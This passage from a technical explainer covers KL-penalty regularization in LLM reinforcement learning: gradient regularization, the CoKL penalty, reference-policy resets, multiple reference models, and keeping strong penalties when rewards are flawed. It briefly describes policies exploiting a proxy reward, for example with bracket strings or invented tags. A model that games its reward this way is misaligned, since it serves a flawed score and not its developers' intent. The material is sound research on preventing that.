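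With the language-model judge on GSM8K, gradient regularization reached 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. The KL penalty had therefore prevented a collapse but left much of the judge's useful information unused. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization did about as well as training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularization, and took about the same time. The proof behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions instead of text, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could fail if the reward has a broad region of wrong but stable scores.

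### Replacing the penalty with a narrower one

Developers often keep a strong penalty to protect abilities that the reward does not measure, but a more specific safeguard may protect them better. In the InstructGPT experiments, RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension tests. Increasing the KL coefficient cut the reward substantially and never fully restored those scores. Mixing pretraining text into the updates restored them with little loss of reward.

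Training with a KL penalty can still narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Before training, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 96.7% of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. After GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.005, it solved 94.7%.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a penalty for this purpose, called CoKL. It compares the two models only on their correct answers:

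CoKL = KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺)

Here π_ref⁺ is the reference model's distribution over correct responses, rescaled to sum to 1, and π⁺ is the same for the policy. In the two-response example, raising the share of correct responses from 20% to 60% incurs a penalty of 0.382 nats under the ordinary KL term and no penalty under CoKL.

Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often in its correct answers, and the policy uses one of them in 90% of its own correct answers. CoKL is then 0.51 nats. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from abandoning a correct method without penalizing it for making fewer mistakes.

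When rewards are 0 or 1, the exponential tilt also preserves the proportions among correct answers, so its CoKL is zero for every β. CoKL penalizes the additional loss of variety that occurs in real training. It works only on prompts the reference model sometimes answers correctly, and it needs a reliable check because it preserves any answer the check counts as correct.

### Resetting the reference model

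Moving the reference model lets the policy go farther without removing the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the procedure, which its Nvidia researchers call a reference policy reset:

1. Train with a KL penalty toward the current reference model.
2. When progress stalls, copy the latest policy, or a recent checkpoint of it, into the reference model.
3. Restart the optimizer, which discards its running averages of earlier gradients.
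4. Continue with the same β, now measuring the KL divergence from the new reference model, and repeat when progress stalls again.

In the two-response example with β = 1, the odds of success grow by a factor of 2.718 in each phase if training reaches the optimum before each reset:

| Phase | Success rate at the end | Fixed β with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.33 |
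| 4 | 93% | 0.25 |

If the reference model is reset to the current policy after each phase of training, the optimal policy after k phases is proportional to the original reference model times exp(kr/β). Training against the original reference model with a fixed coefficient of β/k would give the same policy. Resets also reduce faults that the reward penalizes. For example, if β = 1 and an unsafe completion's reward is 1 lower than that of the alternative, three phases cut its probability from 10% to 0.55%.

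A developer whose penalty is too strong can therefore keep the run and reset the reference model. But with enough resets, the penalty no longer limits the policy's total distance from the original model, and the logged KL divergence no longer shows that distance. In the example, the first two phases end 0.109 and 0.121 nats from their own reference models, while the policy is 0.474 nats from the original. Training code should keep the original model and log the distance from it too.

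A reset also copies any faults the policy has learned into the new reference model. If the policy has begun to exploit the reward, the penalty will then keep it close to that behavior, so a developer should check the gold reward before each reset.

Nvidia researchers introduced these resets in *ProRL* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on math, code, science and logic problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective. This means the policy is approaching its optimum for that β.

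Nvidia's ProRL kept the penalty because its starting model could already write coherent reasoning. It found that the penalty made training more stable and kept the model's responses varied. ProRL combined resets of the reference model with several other changes, including some from DAPO, so its results do not isolate the effect of the resets.

### Resets compared with a smaller coefficient

If resets only weakened the penalty, a smaller fixed β would do the same job. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR summarization. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward and labeled the data for the smaller proxy reward models. They tuned β separately for each method and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's example:

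| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The Pythia 1B experiments used fixed coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets, and coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. No fixed coefficient without resets matched the results with resets. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and β = 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference model and β = 0.06, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

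Another experiment kept the original reference model but lowered the penalty coefficient in each phase, using β in the first, β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on. If every phase reached its optimum, this schedule would produce the same policy as resetting the reference model. It did clearly better than a constant β but worse than resetting.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path the policy takes during training. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradients are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink, and the policy settles where small parameter changes matter less. The proxy reward model also becomes more accurate on the policy's responses during this period. The next phase starts from a region where the reward is reliable, and the penalty keeps the policy near it. Under the decreasing schedule, the penalty still pulls the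 policy toward the original model, so it doesn't keep the policy in that region.

This explanation implies that a developer should keep training for a while after the reward levels off before resetting. Longer phases did give a better gold reward at a given KL divergence, but 400 steps per phase took too much compute for the main experiments. Resets made little difference to DPO, which the paper attributes to DPO having no separate reward model to exploit.

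The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses against reference answers. The table gives the policy's win rates:

| Model | Before | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
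| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets did about as well as an ordinary penalty for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. These runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps and stopped early when the training win rate peaked, which left less time for several full phases. In repeats of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new starting and reward models, resets did worse with the least accurate reward model and better with the most accurate one. The evidence that resets beat a well-tuned fixed β is therefore good for summarization but weak elsewhere.

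### Starting from a better reference model

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can teach the model a behavior that the penalty would otherwise block. In the earlier abstention example, the reference model abstains 0.3% of the time, and β must be below 0.07 for the policy to mostly abstain. If fine-tuning first raises the reference model's abstention rate to 20%, β only needs to be below 0.29. The developer can then keep a penalty four times as strong, which helps protect the model's other behavior.

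Li and colleagues' experiments show how much the starting model can matter. Their model completed none of the navigation tasks when given its full visual history. GRPO with a reward for progress and finishing in the right place raised its success rate to 26.2%. Fine-tuning the original model on 1,600 expert routes instead raised it to 50.8%, and GRPO after fine-tuning added only 0.6 points. The fine-tuned model served as both the starting policy and the reference model, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from each role.

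Fine-tuning can also make the reference model worse. Success after fine-tuning fell from 50.8% to 35.6% when Li and colleagues added written explanations to the same expert routes. A developer should measure a candidate reference model's faults before training, because a strong penalty will preserve them.

Training can also use several reference models, for example one that abstains well and another that writes well. Suppose each reference model πᵢ has a weight wᵢ and the weights sum to 1. The weighted sum of the KL divergences from all of them equals, apart from a constant, the KL divergence from a single combined model:

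π_combined(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · …

The optimal policy is the exponential tilt of this combination. Multiplying probabilities favors responses that are reasonably likely under all the reference models. If one model abstains half the time and the other 0.3% of the time, equal weights give a combined rate of 5.2%, compared with a simple average of 25%. A reference model that almost never shows a behavior can therefore make it rare in the combination, so adding a second reference model may strengthen the penalty on a behavior the developer wants. Each extra model also takes more memory and computation.

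A developer can avoid the veto by using different reference models for different prompts, since the objective treats each prompt separately. The coefficient β can also vary by prompt, so a run could use a very small value on math problems that a program checks and a larger one on open-ended questions that a reward model scores. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, however, so training on one kind still affects its responses to the other.

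### Keeping a strong penalty when the reward is poor

A strong penalty makes the most sense when the reward is roughly right about ordinary responses and badly wrong about strange ones. The reference model rarely writes strings of brackets or invented tags, so a policy that comes to rely on them incurs a large penalty. A correct answer to a math problem that the reference model already solves a third of the time incurs a much smaller one. This fits the results with a language-model judge, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with a penalty and fell to 1.9% without one. A developer who cannot improve the judge has good reason to keep that penalty.

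A larger coefficient does not correct a reward that favors a fault, however. It only limits how much more common the fault becomes. In the navigation experiment, success fell 9.8 points below the starting model with the stronger penalty and 15.4 points below it with the weaker one. If every run in a coefficient sweep has a lower gold reward than the reference model, the developer should stop training on that reward until it is fixed.
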